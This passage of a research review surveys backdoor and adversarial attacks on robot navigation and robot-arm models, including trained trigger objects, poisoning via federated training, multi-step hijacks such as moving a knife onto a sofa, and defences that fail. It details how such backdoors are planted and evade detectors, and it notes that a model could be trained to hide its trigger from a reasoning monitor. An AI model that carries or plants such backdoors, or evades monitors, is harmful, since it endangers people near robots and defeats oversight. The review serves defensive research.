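The closest test on hardware used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot did not follow natural-language instructions. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained its navigation model in simulation with a backdoor that responded to a printed patch on the floor, then ran the model on the real robot. The patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop.

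With the patch present, the robot did what the attacker wanted in 83.5% of trials. Without it, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean model. Three earlier backdoor methods, which had done well in simulation, succeeded in only 21.3%, 34.5% and 57.0% of trials on the same robot.

Huang and colleagues blame the robot's laser readings, which the attacker can't control and which vary with the robot's position even when the patch looks the same. To deal with this, they trained on many versions of the patch. Attack success fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch and to 56.7% without variations in lighting, angle and partial covering.

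A yoga ball is also a fixed object, so a robot might well respond to it less reliably than the simulated agents did. The comparison is limited, because HAMT has no laser scanner that could interfere and a ball looks much the same from every side.

Opinions differ on how well visible objects work as triggers outside simulation. *State Backdoor* (2026) argues that they perform poorly on real robots because they are very sensitive to changes in the surroundings. Its own attack doesn't use a visible object, so its developers have an interest in stressing this weakness.

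The results on robot arms are mixed. *BadVLA* (2025) used a mug and a stick as triggers and reached an attack success rate of up to 98.3% with the stick in simulation. In a later test on a real arm, everyday objects still averaged 79.8%. However, a camera beside a table sees the object from much the same position every time, whereas the view from a moving robot changes. *State Backdoor* is probably too pessimistic about visible triggers in general, but its objection is stronger for navigation than for arms.

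### What happens after the download

People who download a model often fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) to suit their robot and building, but He and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives this.

The 79.8% comes from *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted backdoors in general-purpose robot-arm models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would, to see whether the backdoors survived. BadVLA's backdoor mostly disappeared, with average attack success of 38.8% in simulation and 36.6% on a real arm. A backdoor the researchers designed to last had 91.0% attack success in simulation and 79.8% on the real arm. They measured success by how far the robot's task performance collapsed when the trigger was present, so these figures are not directly comparable with the share of agents that chose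 STOP.

The backdoor stayed largely intact through fine-tuning because it was in the parts of the model that process images and language. Fine-tuning changed those parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements.

The yoga-ball backdoor sits partly in the image encoder, which suggests that it might also survive a user's fine-tuning. But ordinary reinforcement learning cut its success rate from 100% to 73% while the attacker still controlled training, and a user's fine-tuning might weaken it further. Even if it worked only half the time, it would be a serious fault in a robot that passes a yoga ball every day.

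An attacker may not have to publish a whole navigation model, because developers often build on an image encoder that somebody else has trained. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a single compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to every task that relies on it. A company that trains its navigation model on its own clean data could therefore still inherit a backdoor. Another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), lists this kind of transfer as a gap in current research on defences.

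### Finding or disarming the backdoor

He and colleagues suggest four defences but test none of them. The first of the two practical ones is to control who can place objects in the building and to remove anything that doesn't belong, perhaps with software that recognises unfamiliar items. This could catch the yoga ball but not the door or the painting, because both were there before the attacker took a photograph. It also fails if the trigger isn't an object. *StepTrigger* (2026), for example, describes a backdoor in legged robots that depends on the robot's own contact state.

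The second practical measure is to review the robot's behaviour regularly, for instance with surveillance video. A reviewer would look for routes that ended in the wrong place, but ordinary errors can look just like triggered halts. In one example from *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), an agent that nobody had attacked stopped beside a fire extinguisher, 34 metres from its goal. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to notice that the robot keeps stopping at the same object, which requires comparing logs of many runs.

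The other two suggestions involve looking inside the system. One is to use tools that show which parts of a camera image influenced the model's decision. The other is to check that the camera images, the instruction and the chosen action are consistent. The researchers admit that both are difficult, since nobody has a good definition of consistency for a robot moving through a complicated building.

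A defence published in 2026 develops the first of these ideas, for robot arms. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, assume that the user has downloaded a model and can inspect its internal calculations but not retrain it. Their method works in three steps:

1. It records how the model's internal uncertainty normally behaves on a small set of clean runs, and raises an alarm when a new picture produces a very different pattern.
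2. It covers small parts of the picture in turn, to find a region whose removal makes the pattern normal again.
3. It paints over that region and gives the repaired picture to the model.

Against BadVLA, this defence cut average attack success from 100% to 7.0%. With the trigger in view, the arms completed between 84.0% and 97.6% of tasks in each of the four test sets. Compressing the pictures or adding noise to them left attack success at 100%. This is consistent with the yoga-ball backdoor, which still worked after changes to brightness and colour.

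The method would probably help less if the trigger were a door. In these experiments it looked for regions covering up to about 6% of the picture, and a nearby door fills far more. A robot that has to go through the door also needs to see it. Fu and colleagues say they can't guarantee recovery when the trigger is inseparable from an object the task requires, and their system then switches to a fail-safe. If the fail-safe is a halt, an attacker who wanted to stop the robot still succeeds.

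### Could a backdoor protect a private room?

He and colleagues propose keeping robots out of bedrooms with a backdoor, triggered for example by a painting beside the door. The advantage is that it needs no map and could work in a home the robot has never visited. The test with instructions to keep moving past the ball also suggests that a user couldn't easily talk the robot out of stopping, whereas a rule written into a language model's prompt may be easier to override.

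But a trigger used as a lock has to be more reliable than one used in an attack. A 97% success rate can be enough for an attacker. If a robot headed for the bedroom ten times a day and missed the trigger 3% of the time, it would get in about twice a week.

The model also responds to the object regardless of the room. If someone takes the painting down, the protection ends without warning. If the painting is visible from the corridor, the robot may halt there on its way to the kitchen. Anyone who finds out what the trigger is can stop the robot elsewhere in the house by taking a copy there.

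Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that their altered objects could create no-go zones where agents stop regardless of the instruction. In their R2R tests, however, the agent failed to stop in about a quarter of cases, and the effect was much smaller on the longer RxR routes. People other than the owner of the house could also set up such a zone.

A rule outside the model is a better way to keep the robot out of the bedroom. The owner marks the room on a map, and separate software blocks any movement into it. The rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets the camera images, the owner can change it without retraining the model, and anyone can test it by sending the robot to the bedroom door.

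The TurtleBot3 experiment shows why the check has to be separate. In one demonstration, the patch made the robot drive straight into an obstacle. The laser scanner was working normally and the model was receiving its readings, but the backdoor made the model ignore them.

An outside rule requires the robot to know where it is, and a robot that navigates by camera alone may not know this accurately enough. Training such a robot to stop at a marker could be a useful second layer of protection, but the training doesn't have to be secret. A manufacturer could state openly that its robots stop at a certain "no entry" marker, and testers could then measure how often they do. A hidden response would make testing harder, because a tester who found it could not tell whether the manufacturer or an attacker had put it there.

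## A dishonest participant in shared training

The attacker in the yoga-ball study controlled all the training and published the finished model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an honest company's model if the company lets its customers' robots do part of the training. In federated learning, each robot trains a copy of the model on data from its own home and sends only the resulting changes to the company's server, which combines them into one shared model.

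*FedVLN* (Zhou and Wang, 2022) applied federated learning to navigation agents to protect privacy. An agent that learns routes in a home needs pictures of the rooms and the instructions people gave there. These reveal what the house looks like and what people in it say and do, so some owners would refuse to upload them. With federated learning, this data stays in the house, but that also means the server can't check what a home trained on.

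### How homes train one model together

Training happens in rounds. In the R2R experiments, 61 scanned buildings stand in for the homes. Each round, the server picks about a fifth of them and sends them the current model. Each home trains the model for a few passes over its own data and sends back an update, $\Delta w_i$, which is the difference between the model it now has and the one it received. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

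$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n_{\text{total}}} \Delta w_i$$

Here *n_i* is the number of training examples in home *i*, *n_total* is the total across the homes picked for that round, and *η* controls how far the server moves the model. A home with 200 of the round's 1,000 examples has a weight of one fifth.

Federated learning barely harms navigation. Zhou and Wang tested two recurrent agents, EnvDrop and CLIP-ViL, in buildings that were new to them. EnvDrop's success rate was 47.5% with federated learning and 44.5% when the server had all the data. CLIP-ViL's rates were 53.4% and 53.6%, respectively. Federated learning does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker might be able to reconstruct a home's data from its updates. Zhou and Wang did not study that risk.

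An update is a very long list of numbers, and the server can't use it to check whether the pictures were genuine or the routes correct. Houses differ greatly in size and layout, and people describe the same route in different ways (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *pFedNavi*), so honest updates differ too, and an unusual one doesn't prove tampering. The server also has to rely on each home's count of its own examples. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, gives every participant equal weight so that an attacker can't gain influence by exaggerating its count.

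### Poisoning from five homes

In *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (2024, first posted in 2022), Zhang, Di and colleagues tested whether dishonest households could plant a backdoor in the shared model. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) cites the paper for this threat.

In the main tests, the attacker controlled five of the 61 homes. The server picked 12 homes per round, so on average one of them was the attacker's. If the server picks at random, about 32% of rounds include none of the attacker's homes and about 25% include two or more.

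The trigger was a fixed pattern of random noise. In the dishonest homes, the researchers added it to one of the agent's views at about 30% of steps. At those steps, training treated a move towards the marked view as correct, regardless of the instruction, and reinforcement learning rewarded it. The server then averaged the updates from these homes with the honest ones and sent the result to every home. The attacker needed no access to the server or to anyone else's data.

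Zhang and colleagues tested the shared model in the 61 training buildings and in 11 buildings not used in training. Attack success is the share of marked steps at which the agent moved towards the mark. Each cell in the table gives the result for the training buildings, then for the others.

| Routes and agent | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, poisoned model | SR, clean model | SR, poisoned model |
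|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 8% / 5% | 71% / 68% | 55.0% / 46.5% | 54.8% / 46.5% |
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 7% / 5% | 87% / 85% | 60.4% / 53.4% | 60.1% / 52.2% |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 12% / 8% | 67% / 66% | 36.8% / 33.5% | 37.3% / 33.2% |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 9% / 9% | 68% / 73% | 44.2% / 39.4% | 43.8% / 38.4% |

The backdoor worked about as well in new buildings as in familiar ones, so an attacker could use it in a house that was not part of the training. It reduced performance on ordinary navigation by at most 1.2 percentage points.

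A cruder attack, adapted from image classification, reached 89% with EnvDrop in unseen R2R buildings but cut SR from 46.5% to 42.1%. Zhang and colleagues count this drop as a failure, but a company with no clean model for comparison could easily overlook it.

With 10 or more dishonest homes, the attack's success rate was close to 100%. With 20 or more, ordinary navigation became noticeably worse. The researchers didn't test one to four dishonest homes, so the study doesn't show that a single one would be enough.

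### From one step to a whole route

In the paper's illustration, red flags lead an agent to a bedroom when the user has sent it to the kitchen. In the experiments, the mark appeared at about 10% of steps and only single choices were counted, so they did not test whether an attacker could lead the agent to a chosen room.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a detour takes five moves, the attacker marks every one, and the agent's choices are independent. The chance that it follows all five marks is

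$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.68^5 \approx 0.15$$

for CLIP-ViL and EnvDrop in unseen R2R buildings. A long detour would therefore fail more often than it worked. A single mark at a bedroom door could still be enough to get the robot inside, though the backdoor would not make it stay there.

The mark is a bigger weakness in the evidence. The researchers digitally added a noise pattern as large as the whole camera view, whereas a real object covers only part of the view and looks different from each position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy "may not be practical enough". The yoga ball was a much more realistic trigger. The federated experiment is good evidence that a backdoor survives averaging with honest updates, but it gives little reason to think that a real flag or poster would set it off.

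### Why the usual defences failed

A server can replace the plain average with a rule designed to resist bad updates. Zhang and colleagues tried five:

- Median takes the middle value for each number in the updates.
- Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are most alike and discards the others.
- Bulyan applies Multi-Krum, then a trimmed mean.
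- FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset, which it uses to work out what an honest update should look like.

The next table gives attack success in unseen buildings for each of these rules and for the researchers' own defence, prompt-based aggregation. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Server's rule | R2R, EnvDrop | R2R, CLIP-ViL | RxR, EnvDrop | RxR, CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
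| Plain average | 68% | 85% | 66% | 73% |
| Median | 72% | 88% | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 74% | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| Multi-Krum | 75% | 96% | – | – |
| Bulyan | 77% | 94% | 77% | 76% |
| FLTrust | 88% | 97% | 75% | 96% |
| Prompt-based aggregation | 64% | 76% | 41% | 49% |
| The same, against an attacker who adapts | 68% | 80% | – | – |

The standard rules did worse than the plain average in 15 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences between houses. A rule that discards unusual updates may discard the update from an honest home with an unusual layout and keep the attacker's. If the server is configured for one attacker among 12 homes, Multi-Krum keeps eight updates, so with equal weights an attacker whose update is kept has one eighth of the influence instead of one twelfth.

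FLTrust also harmed navigation when nobody was attacking. In unseen R2R buildings, EnvDrop's SR was 37.8% with FLTrust and 46.5% with the plain average.

### Prompt-based aggregation, step by step

Prompt-based aggregation looks for a side effect of the backdoor. Honest training strengthens the connection between the words of the instruction and what the agent sees, while poisoned training weakens it because the agent learns to ignore the words when the mark is in view. This should affect the model's attention layer, which determines how much each word matters at each step. But each home trains the model only briefly in each round, so the layer's many weights hardly change. The defence therefore adds two short lists of numbers, called prompts although they contain no text, which are much smaller than the layer and change quickly.

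1. The server sends each chosen home the shared model and the same two prompts. The model adds one prompt to its representation of the view and the other to its representation of the words, just before the attention layer.
2. The home trains as usual, which changes both the model and the prompts, and sends back both sets of changes.
3. For each number in the prompts, the server records only whether it went up or down. It then compares every pair of homes:

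$$\text{Sim}(i, j) = \cos\big(\text{sign}(\Delta p_i), \text{sign}(\Delta p_j)\big)$$

4. The server selects the home that is most similar to the others, then repeats this with the remaining homes until it reaches a limit that depends on how many attackers it expects.
5. It averages the model updates from the selected homes, ignores the rest, and resets the prompts for the next round.

For example, if the prompts contain 1,000 numbers and two homes move 800 of them in the same direction and the other 200 in opposite directions, their similarity is (800 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.6.

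The same procedure worked less well when the researchers applied it to the attention layer's weights. In the round they examined, the prompts distinguished the dishonest home from the others, but the weights did not.

The defence had little effect on ordinary navigation. Without an attack, SR in unseen R2R buildings was 46.5% for EnvDrop and 52.7% for CLIP-ViL with the defence, compared with 46.5% and 53.4% under plain averaging. The table with these results contains at least one misprint, because it lists an SPL of 52.8% beside an SR of 46.5%, and SPL can't exceed SR.

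Prompt-based aggregation was the best rule in every column. Compared with plain averaging, it cut attack success by about 25 points on RxR, but on R2R by only four points for EnvDrop and nine for CLIP-ViL. The researchers give no error bars, so the four-point difference could be chance. Even with this rule, an agent that moves towards the attacker's mark 64% of the time is still dangerous.

### Attackers who know the defence

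Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the prompts and returns them unchanged to hide the effects of poisoned training. They conclude that the defence still worked, because unchanged prompts look different from those of honest homes. But with EnvDrop in unseen buildings, attack success rose from 64% to 68%, the same as with a plain average, so the defence gave no protection in that case. They did not test an attacker who sends honest-looking prompts along with a poisoned model, even though the server cannot check that the two come from the same training.

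Later research outside robotics gives more reason for doubt. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven defences in image classification, with 20 participants. One dishonest participant was enough to defeat Krum, the rule Multi-Krum is based on, and four were enough to defeat the strongest defence. The attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, a much stronger assumption than Zhang and colleagues make. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues chose this worst case because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers.

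They also found a defence that held in all their tests. It first filters out or limits updates that are far from the rest, then briefly trains the combined model on clean data. An attacker who makes a backdoor strong enough to survive the extra training also makes their update easier to spot.

This defence requires the server to have some clean data, and Dao and colleagues object that this contradicts the privacy federated learning is meant to provide. The objection is weaker for a robot company, which could record routes in its own test homes, but a few test homes may not resemble customers' homes closely enough. FLTrust also relied on clean data, and it performed badly on navigation.

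Other work suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the threat. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) concludes that backdoors remain a danger but work less consistently when the server picks participants at random and their data varies. The navigation study already included both conditions, so this criticism applies less to it than to most laboratory studies.

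### Who could take part

A more serious objection is that an attacker may need to control many homes. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that some attack studies assume control of 25% of participants. For Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The paper found that simple defences were enough when the attacker controlled a realistic share of participants, but it tested attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors.

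Five homes out of 61 is about 8.2%. In a small pilot, an attacker might reach that share by buying or breaking into a few robots. In a fleet of 10,000 homes, the same share would be about 820 homes. The navigation study does not show whether a smaller share would be enough in a larger fleet.

It is unclear whether any robot maker trains navigation models with federated learning, although Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri were already using it commercially by 2021. Research from 2026 still treats it as an open problem for robots. *pFedNavi* uses the R2R and RxR buildings and simulates all the homes on a single machine. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, which deals with robot arms, say that each site currently adapts a released model alone and discards the data it later collects.

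Their results suggest this could change. In simulation, one model completed 97.5% of tasks after federated training, compared with 97.0% after training on pooled data. Sending a small add-on to the model instead of the whole model reduced each transfer from 7.24 to 0.24 gigabytes, with the same success rate. On physical robot arms, training on pooled data still worked better.

If companies adopt shared training, the risk will depend on who takes part. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoning is unlikely among a few dozen banks or hospitals, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. A company that trains on robots in customers' homes has much less control, because anyone who buys a robot could become a participant.

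## A trigger that starts a whole sequence of actions

The yoga-ball backdoor and the one planted through shared training each changed a single choice. *BEAT*, posted in October 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a backdoor that triggers a longer sequence of actions. When a household agent with this backdoor sees a particular object, it drops the user's task and takes about nine steps towards a goal the attacker has chosen. In one test, an agent that sees a knife picks it up and puts it on the sofa.

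### How the attacker's plan takes over

The agents run on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, the current camera image and a written history of the agent's actions, then chooses the next action. As in the yoga-ball study, the attacker publishes the tampered model for others to download.

Suppose *t\** is the step at which the trigger first comes into view. The attacker wants the agent to switch policies at that point:

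$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{normal}} & \text{if } t < t^* \\ \pi_{\text{attack}} & \text{if } t \geq t^* \end{cases}$$

The agent never switches back, so it should continue the attacker's plan even when the knife is out of view. The model receives only the current image, so it has to infer its progress from the written history.

The researchers used two simulated environments. In VAB-OmniGibson, the agent has 20 fairly basic actions, such as turning left or grasping an object, and moving the knife to the sofa typically takes at least six of them. In EB-ALFRED, the agent has eight broader skill types. The trigger there is a vase, which the agent is meant to pick up and drop on the floor.

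### Why an object is a harder trigger than a word

A knife used as a visual trigger looks different from every position, whereas a trigger word in an instruction is always spelled the same way. Seen from the end, the knife looks like a thin line, and a bowl may hide half of it. The model has to respond to all these views, but not to a spoon or an empty worktop.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on a mixture of ordinary and attack demonstrations. For each attack demonstration, they let a normal agent work on a household task until the trigger came into view, then had a script carry out the attacker's plan. This taught the models how to carry out the plan but not when to start it. In the worst case, an agent began reasoning about the attack in 81.3% of tests with no trigger.

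A second stage of training used paired scenes. The researchers took the moment when the trigger first appeared, removed the object from the simulated room and replayed the same actions. This gave them two images with the same room, viewpoint and history, one with the object and one without. They then trained the model to prefer the attacker's action for the first image and the ordinary action for the second. The main part of the loss is

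$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{preferred}})}{\pi_{\text{first}}(a_{\text{preferred}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{other}})}{\pi_{\text{first}}(a_{\text{other}})}\right)$$

*π* is the model in training and *π_first* is the model after the first stage. The function *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when *π* becomes more likely than *π_first* to choose the preferred action and less likely to choose the other one. The room is the same in both images, so only the object distinguishes them.

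### What the agents did

The table covers 100 scenes with the trigger and 100 without. "Mixed" means the first stage only, and "paired" means both stages. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support the second stage with images, so GPT-4o has no paired results.

| Environment and model | Ordinary tasks completed: clean / mixed / paired | Attack success: mixed / paired | False activations: mixed / paired |
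|---|---|---|---|
| VAB-OmniGibson, Qwen2-VL | 17% / 10% / 18% | 47.6% / 77.9% | 7% / 0% |
| VAB-OmniGibson, InternVL3 | 19% / 11% / 23% | 46.5% / 74.1% | 50% / 0% |
| VAB-OmniGibson, GPT-4o | 27% / 23% / – | 32.4% / – | 10% / – |
| EB-ALFRED, Qwen2-VL | 32% / 17% / 34% | 40.2% / 59.2% | 22.5% / 0% |
| EB-ALFRED, InternVL3 | 24% / 16% / 26% | 69.0% / 80.8% | 81.3% / 0% |
| EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o | 36% / 14% / – | 55.8% / – | 19.5% / – |

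Paired training eliminated false activations in these tests, although with only 100 scenes the true rate could still be about 3%. It also restored ordinary performance. The researchers suggest it can improve on clean training, but the differences are only one to four percentage points and could be due to chance.

The agents were much better at the attacker's task than at the user's. Qwen2-VL completed the knife plan in 77.9% of cases but only 18% of ordinary tasks in the same environment. The gap is understandable because the attacker has one fixed goal and many demonstrations of it, while users ask for many different things. Nobody would deploy an agent that fails four out of five tasks in a home, so the study is more relevant to future agents than to current products.

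If each of the nine steps had to succeed independently, a 77.9% success rate would require the following reliability per step:

$$0.779^{1/9} \approx 0.97$$

If each step succeeded at the better R2R agent's rate of 85% in the shared-training study, all nine steps would succeed only 23% of the time. The comparison is rough because a household agent can retry a failed step.

Each test set had 100 scenes, but several of the rates aren't whole numbers, so the researchers must have left some scenes out or averaged several runs. If they left out scenes where the agent never saw the trigger, the attack would succeed less often in practice than the table suggests.

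Attacks failed for different reasons in the two environments. In EB-ALFRED, most failed attacks never started, because the vase was small or partly hidden or the agent was already holding something. In VAB-OmniGibson, the simulator draws labelled boxes around objects, which makes the knife easier to recognise. There, the agent could start the plan but then fail to move, turn or grasp correctly. Recognising the trigger and completing the plan are separate skills. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the agent recognised the trigger almost perfectly but completed the plan at most 67.6% of the time.

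The backdoor also started in 92.3% of cases when knives appeared in unlikely settings, such as bathrooms, gardens and garages. In EB-ALFRED, it also started in example scenes containing several vases of different designs. The yoga-ball study did not establish whether a backdoor responds to one particular object or to a type of object, but these examples suggest that it can respond to a type. That would let an attacker reach many homes without placing anything in them, but it would also make accidental discovery more likely.

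### Deviation without a goal

An attacker can plant a backdoor without choosing what the robot will do when it is triggered. *BadVLA*, from May 2025, attacks models that turn images and an instruction directly into robot-arm movements. Each output is a small change in the position and angle of the hand, plus a command to the gripper. The attacker only wants the task to fail when the trigger is in view.

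The attack first alters the part of the model that processes images. It keeps the features of ordinary images as they were and pushes the features of images with the trigger as far from them as possible. This training reduced the cosine similarity between the features of an image with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean data alone. Because the rest of the model was never trained on the altered features, its response to them is unpredictable. In contrast, He and colleagues moved pictures of the yoga ball towards one definite meaning, "Stop".

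The arm starts on a normal path and then drifts away from it, with errors building up until it misses the object it should grasp. In four sets of simulated tabletop tasks, the tampered OpenVLA model completed between 93.3% and 100% of tasks without the trigger, and at most 5% with it. The researchers' attack success rate combines both results:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}}\right) \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

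*T* is the share of tasks completed with the trigger in view, *C* is the share completed without it, and "before" and "after" refer to the tampering. In one set of tasks, *T* fell to 0 and *C* fell from 96.7% to 95.0%, giving an attack success rate of 98.2%. A high rate means that the arm fails when the trigger is in view and works almost as well as before when it isn't. It doesn't mean that the arm does something the attacker chose, and the researchers leave such targeted attacks to future work.

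### What each kind of deviation means for harm

An untargeted deviation is enough for sabotage. The attacker can't choose the movement but can influence when it happens by placing the trigger, so the harm depends on what the robot is doing at that moment. An arm stacking plastic blocks will drop one, while an arm pouring hot water near someone could burn them. The user will probably notice soon, because the task visibly fails.

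A targeted deviation lets the attacker choose the result, such as a knife on a sofa where a child might sit. The robot picks up the knife, carries it and puts it down, all of which are ordinary actions. A collision check would not flag any of them, and a user in another room might not notice until later. But the attacker also needs a robot that can carry out the plan and the right objects within its reach.

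Some attacks trigger a single movement instead of a whole plan. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes an attack called DropVLA that makes a robot arm open its gripper when the instruction contains a certain word and the image contains a red dot. Like a forced STOP, this takes no planning, but it is dangerous if the arm is holding a knife.

Targeted plans are harder to plant, especially with little poisoned data. According to *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, this is because a few poisoned examples link the trigger only weakly to the attacker's goal, and the far more numerous clean examples interfere with what the model learns from them. *AttackVLA* argues that a backdoor still suits targeted attacks better than an adversarial change does, because training can teach the model movements it couldn't previously make. Its targeted attack uses an object in the scene and a phrase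 in the instruction, so the attacker would need some influence over what the user says to the robot.

### Catching a backdoor while the robot works

Detection works very well against untargeted backdoors. TrustVLA, a defence by Fu and colleagues, finds the trigger in the image and paints over it. It detected BadVLA's trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 simulated runs and the longer-lasting backdoor by Zhou, Wei and colleagues in all 2,000. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack.

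Repairing the image was harder on a real arm. With a purple block as the trigger, the tampered model completed 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 on a task with toy strawberries and 24 of 30 on a stacking task. Without the trigger, the same model completed 17 and 28 runs respectively. The defence inspects the model's internal calculations, so it wouldn't work for a robot whose model runs on another company's servers. Fu and colleagues also tried two versions of an attack designed to evade their detector and caught both in every run, but they don't claim that it withstands attackers who know how it works.

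The results are much worse for backdoors with a goal. *TMT* compares its own detector with TrustVLA on three attacks, including GoBA, in which a box in the scene redirects the arm to a different goal. It sets up the detectors with clean runs of three tasks and tests them on seven other tasks. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs with at least one alarm.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | TrustVLA: caught / false alarms | TMT: caught / false alarms |
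|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| GoBA | The arm pursues another goal | 18.0% / 50.9% | 83.4% / 8.6% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 0.4% / 0.4% | 73.6% / 0% |

TrustVLA flagged GoBA's clean runs more often than its triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks were only part of the problem, because TrustVLA still caught just 18.6% of triggered runs when the researchers gave it clean runs of every task. BadVLA is probably easier to detect because it works by producing features unlike anything in normal operation. A backdoor with a goal has to leave the model able to act sensibly, so the model's internal state looks more normal.

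TMT's first check is whether the model's representation of the input looks like those from clean runs. Its second is whether that representation changes normally from one layer of the model to the next. The comparison with TrustVLA favours TMT in one respect, because the second check concentrates on a single pair of layers that TMT selects after catching a triggered run on a familiar task. TrustVLA gets no such help. Against DropVLA on new tasks, TMT's first check alone caught only 15.2% of triggered runs, so the first attack on a robot might well go unnoticed.

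Even the better detector would raise mostly false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose the trigger appears in one run in 1,000. With TMT's results for GoBA, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.834}{0.001 \times 0.834 + 0.999 \times 0.086} \approx 0.01$$

About 99 alarms in 100 would be false, and staff would soon ignore them. On a real arm, TMT caught every GoBA run without a false alarm, but so did a simple anomaly detector that had caught 0.6% of such runs in simulation. The real-arm test was probably too easy to show how well TMT works in general.

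BEAT's backdoor also resisted some simple defences. Grouping the model's internal states caught 45% of the attacker's actions and wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary ones. When the prompt included a sentence forbidding harmful actions, attack success fell from 77.9% to 64.7%. But it fell to 65.9% when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning, so the warning may have worked no better than any other change of wording.

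The agents in *BEAT* also wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers counted a false activation when an agent mentioned the trigger there. A monitor that reads this reasoning might therefore catch the backdoor, though the researchers didn't test one. An attacker could probably train the model to leave the trigger out.

Further training on clean data removed BEAT's backdoor completely. The researchers consider this too expensive for many users, but a company that adapts a downloaded model to its own robot would do it anyway. Retraining isn't a reliable cure, because the results for BadVLA conflict. BadVLA's developers still measured average attack success of at least 90.6% after retraining on other tasks, while Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared. The TMT team also removed backdoors by training on matching scenes with and without the trigger, which raised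 task success with the trigger present from almost zero to over 92%. An owner must know the trigger to do this.

### What carries over to navigation

None of these experiments used an agent that follows a written route. The robot arms in the BadVLA, TrustVLA and TMT tests stayed at a table. BEAT's agents moved between rooms, but in VAB-OmniGibson a single command takes the agent to a random position in a named room, so it doesn't have to find the way.

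The finding most likely to carry over to navigation is that a model can learn to recognise an object from many angles and respond only when it is present. Navigation agents also see objects from changing positions, and pairs of scenes with and without the object would be easy to make in a simulator. BadVLA's method might transfer too, because Qwen-RobotNav turns camera images into waypoints much as an arm model turns them into hand movements. Unfamiliar image features could therefore send the robot off its route.

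It is less certain that a trigger could send a robot to a chosen room. The attacker's plans in BEAT begin with the trigger itself, which the agent can see and pick up. A robot that is triggered by a painting in a corridor to go to the bedroom has to find a room it can't see, possibly in a building it has never visited. It could use its ordinary navigation skills, but those fail on roughly a quarter of routes even in simulation. A nearby destination, such as the next open door, would be a more realistic goal.

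Detection may also be harder on a moving robot. TMT's false alarms on clean runs of the GoBA model rose from 0.6% when every task was familiar to 8.6% on new tasks, and a navigation agent constantly enters new rooms. To test this, researchers could plant a targeted backdoor in an R2R agent, let it follow its routes without help, and count how often it ends up in the room the attacker chose. They would also need to count the detector's false alarms in unfamiliar buildings when no trigger is present.

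## Altered objects, lighting and camera images that mislead an untampered robot

An attacker who has no influence over a robot's training can still alter its camera images. Researchers have tried this on navigation agents in three main ways: recolouring a piece of furniture, controlling the lights, and adding a smooth haze to the images. All three made agents fail much more often. However, the tests were only in simulation, and each attack relied on information or access that an ordinary intruder wouldn't have.

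### A recoloured sofa

Yang and colleagues recoloured furniture in the scanned buildings of the R2R dataset to make the navigation model HAMT stop or change its route. They give two example crimes. An attacker could end a surveillance drone's rounds early by triggering a single STOP, but to divert a delivery robot they would have to cause several wrong moves in a row and then make it STOP where they want it.

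The attacker in this study has HAMT's weights and a 3D scan of the building, and changes only the surface colours of one object. Unlike the yoga ball, the unaltered object has no special effect on the model, so the attacker has to work out which colours will mislead it.

The method starts with a spot on the robot's likely route and a large object there, such as a sofa, table or cabinet. A differentiable renderer draws the scene. This kind of software can also calculate how a small change of colour on the object would alter the picture. Once HAMT has processed the picture, the researchers calculate backwards through the model and the renderer to find which colour changes would make the attacker's choices more likely. They adjust the surface slightly and repeat the process, reducing this loss:

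$$L = -(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \cdots + \ln p_n)$$

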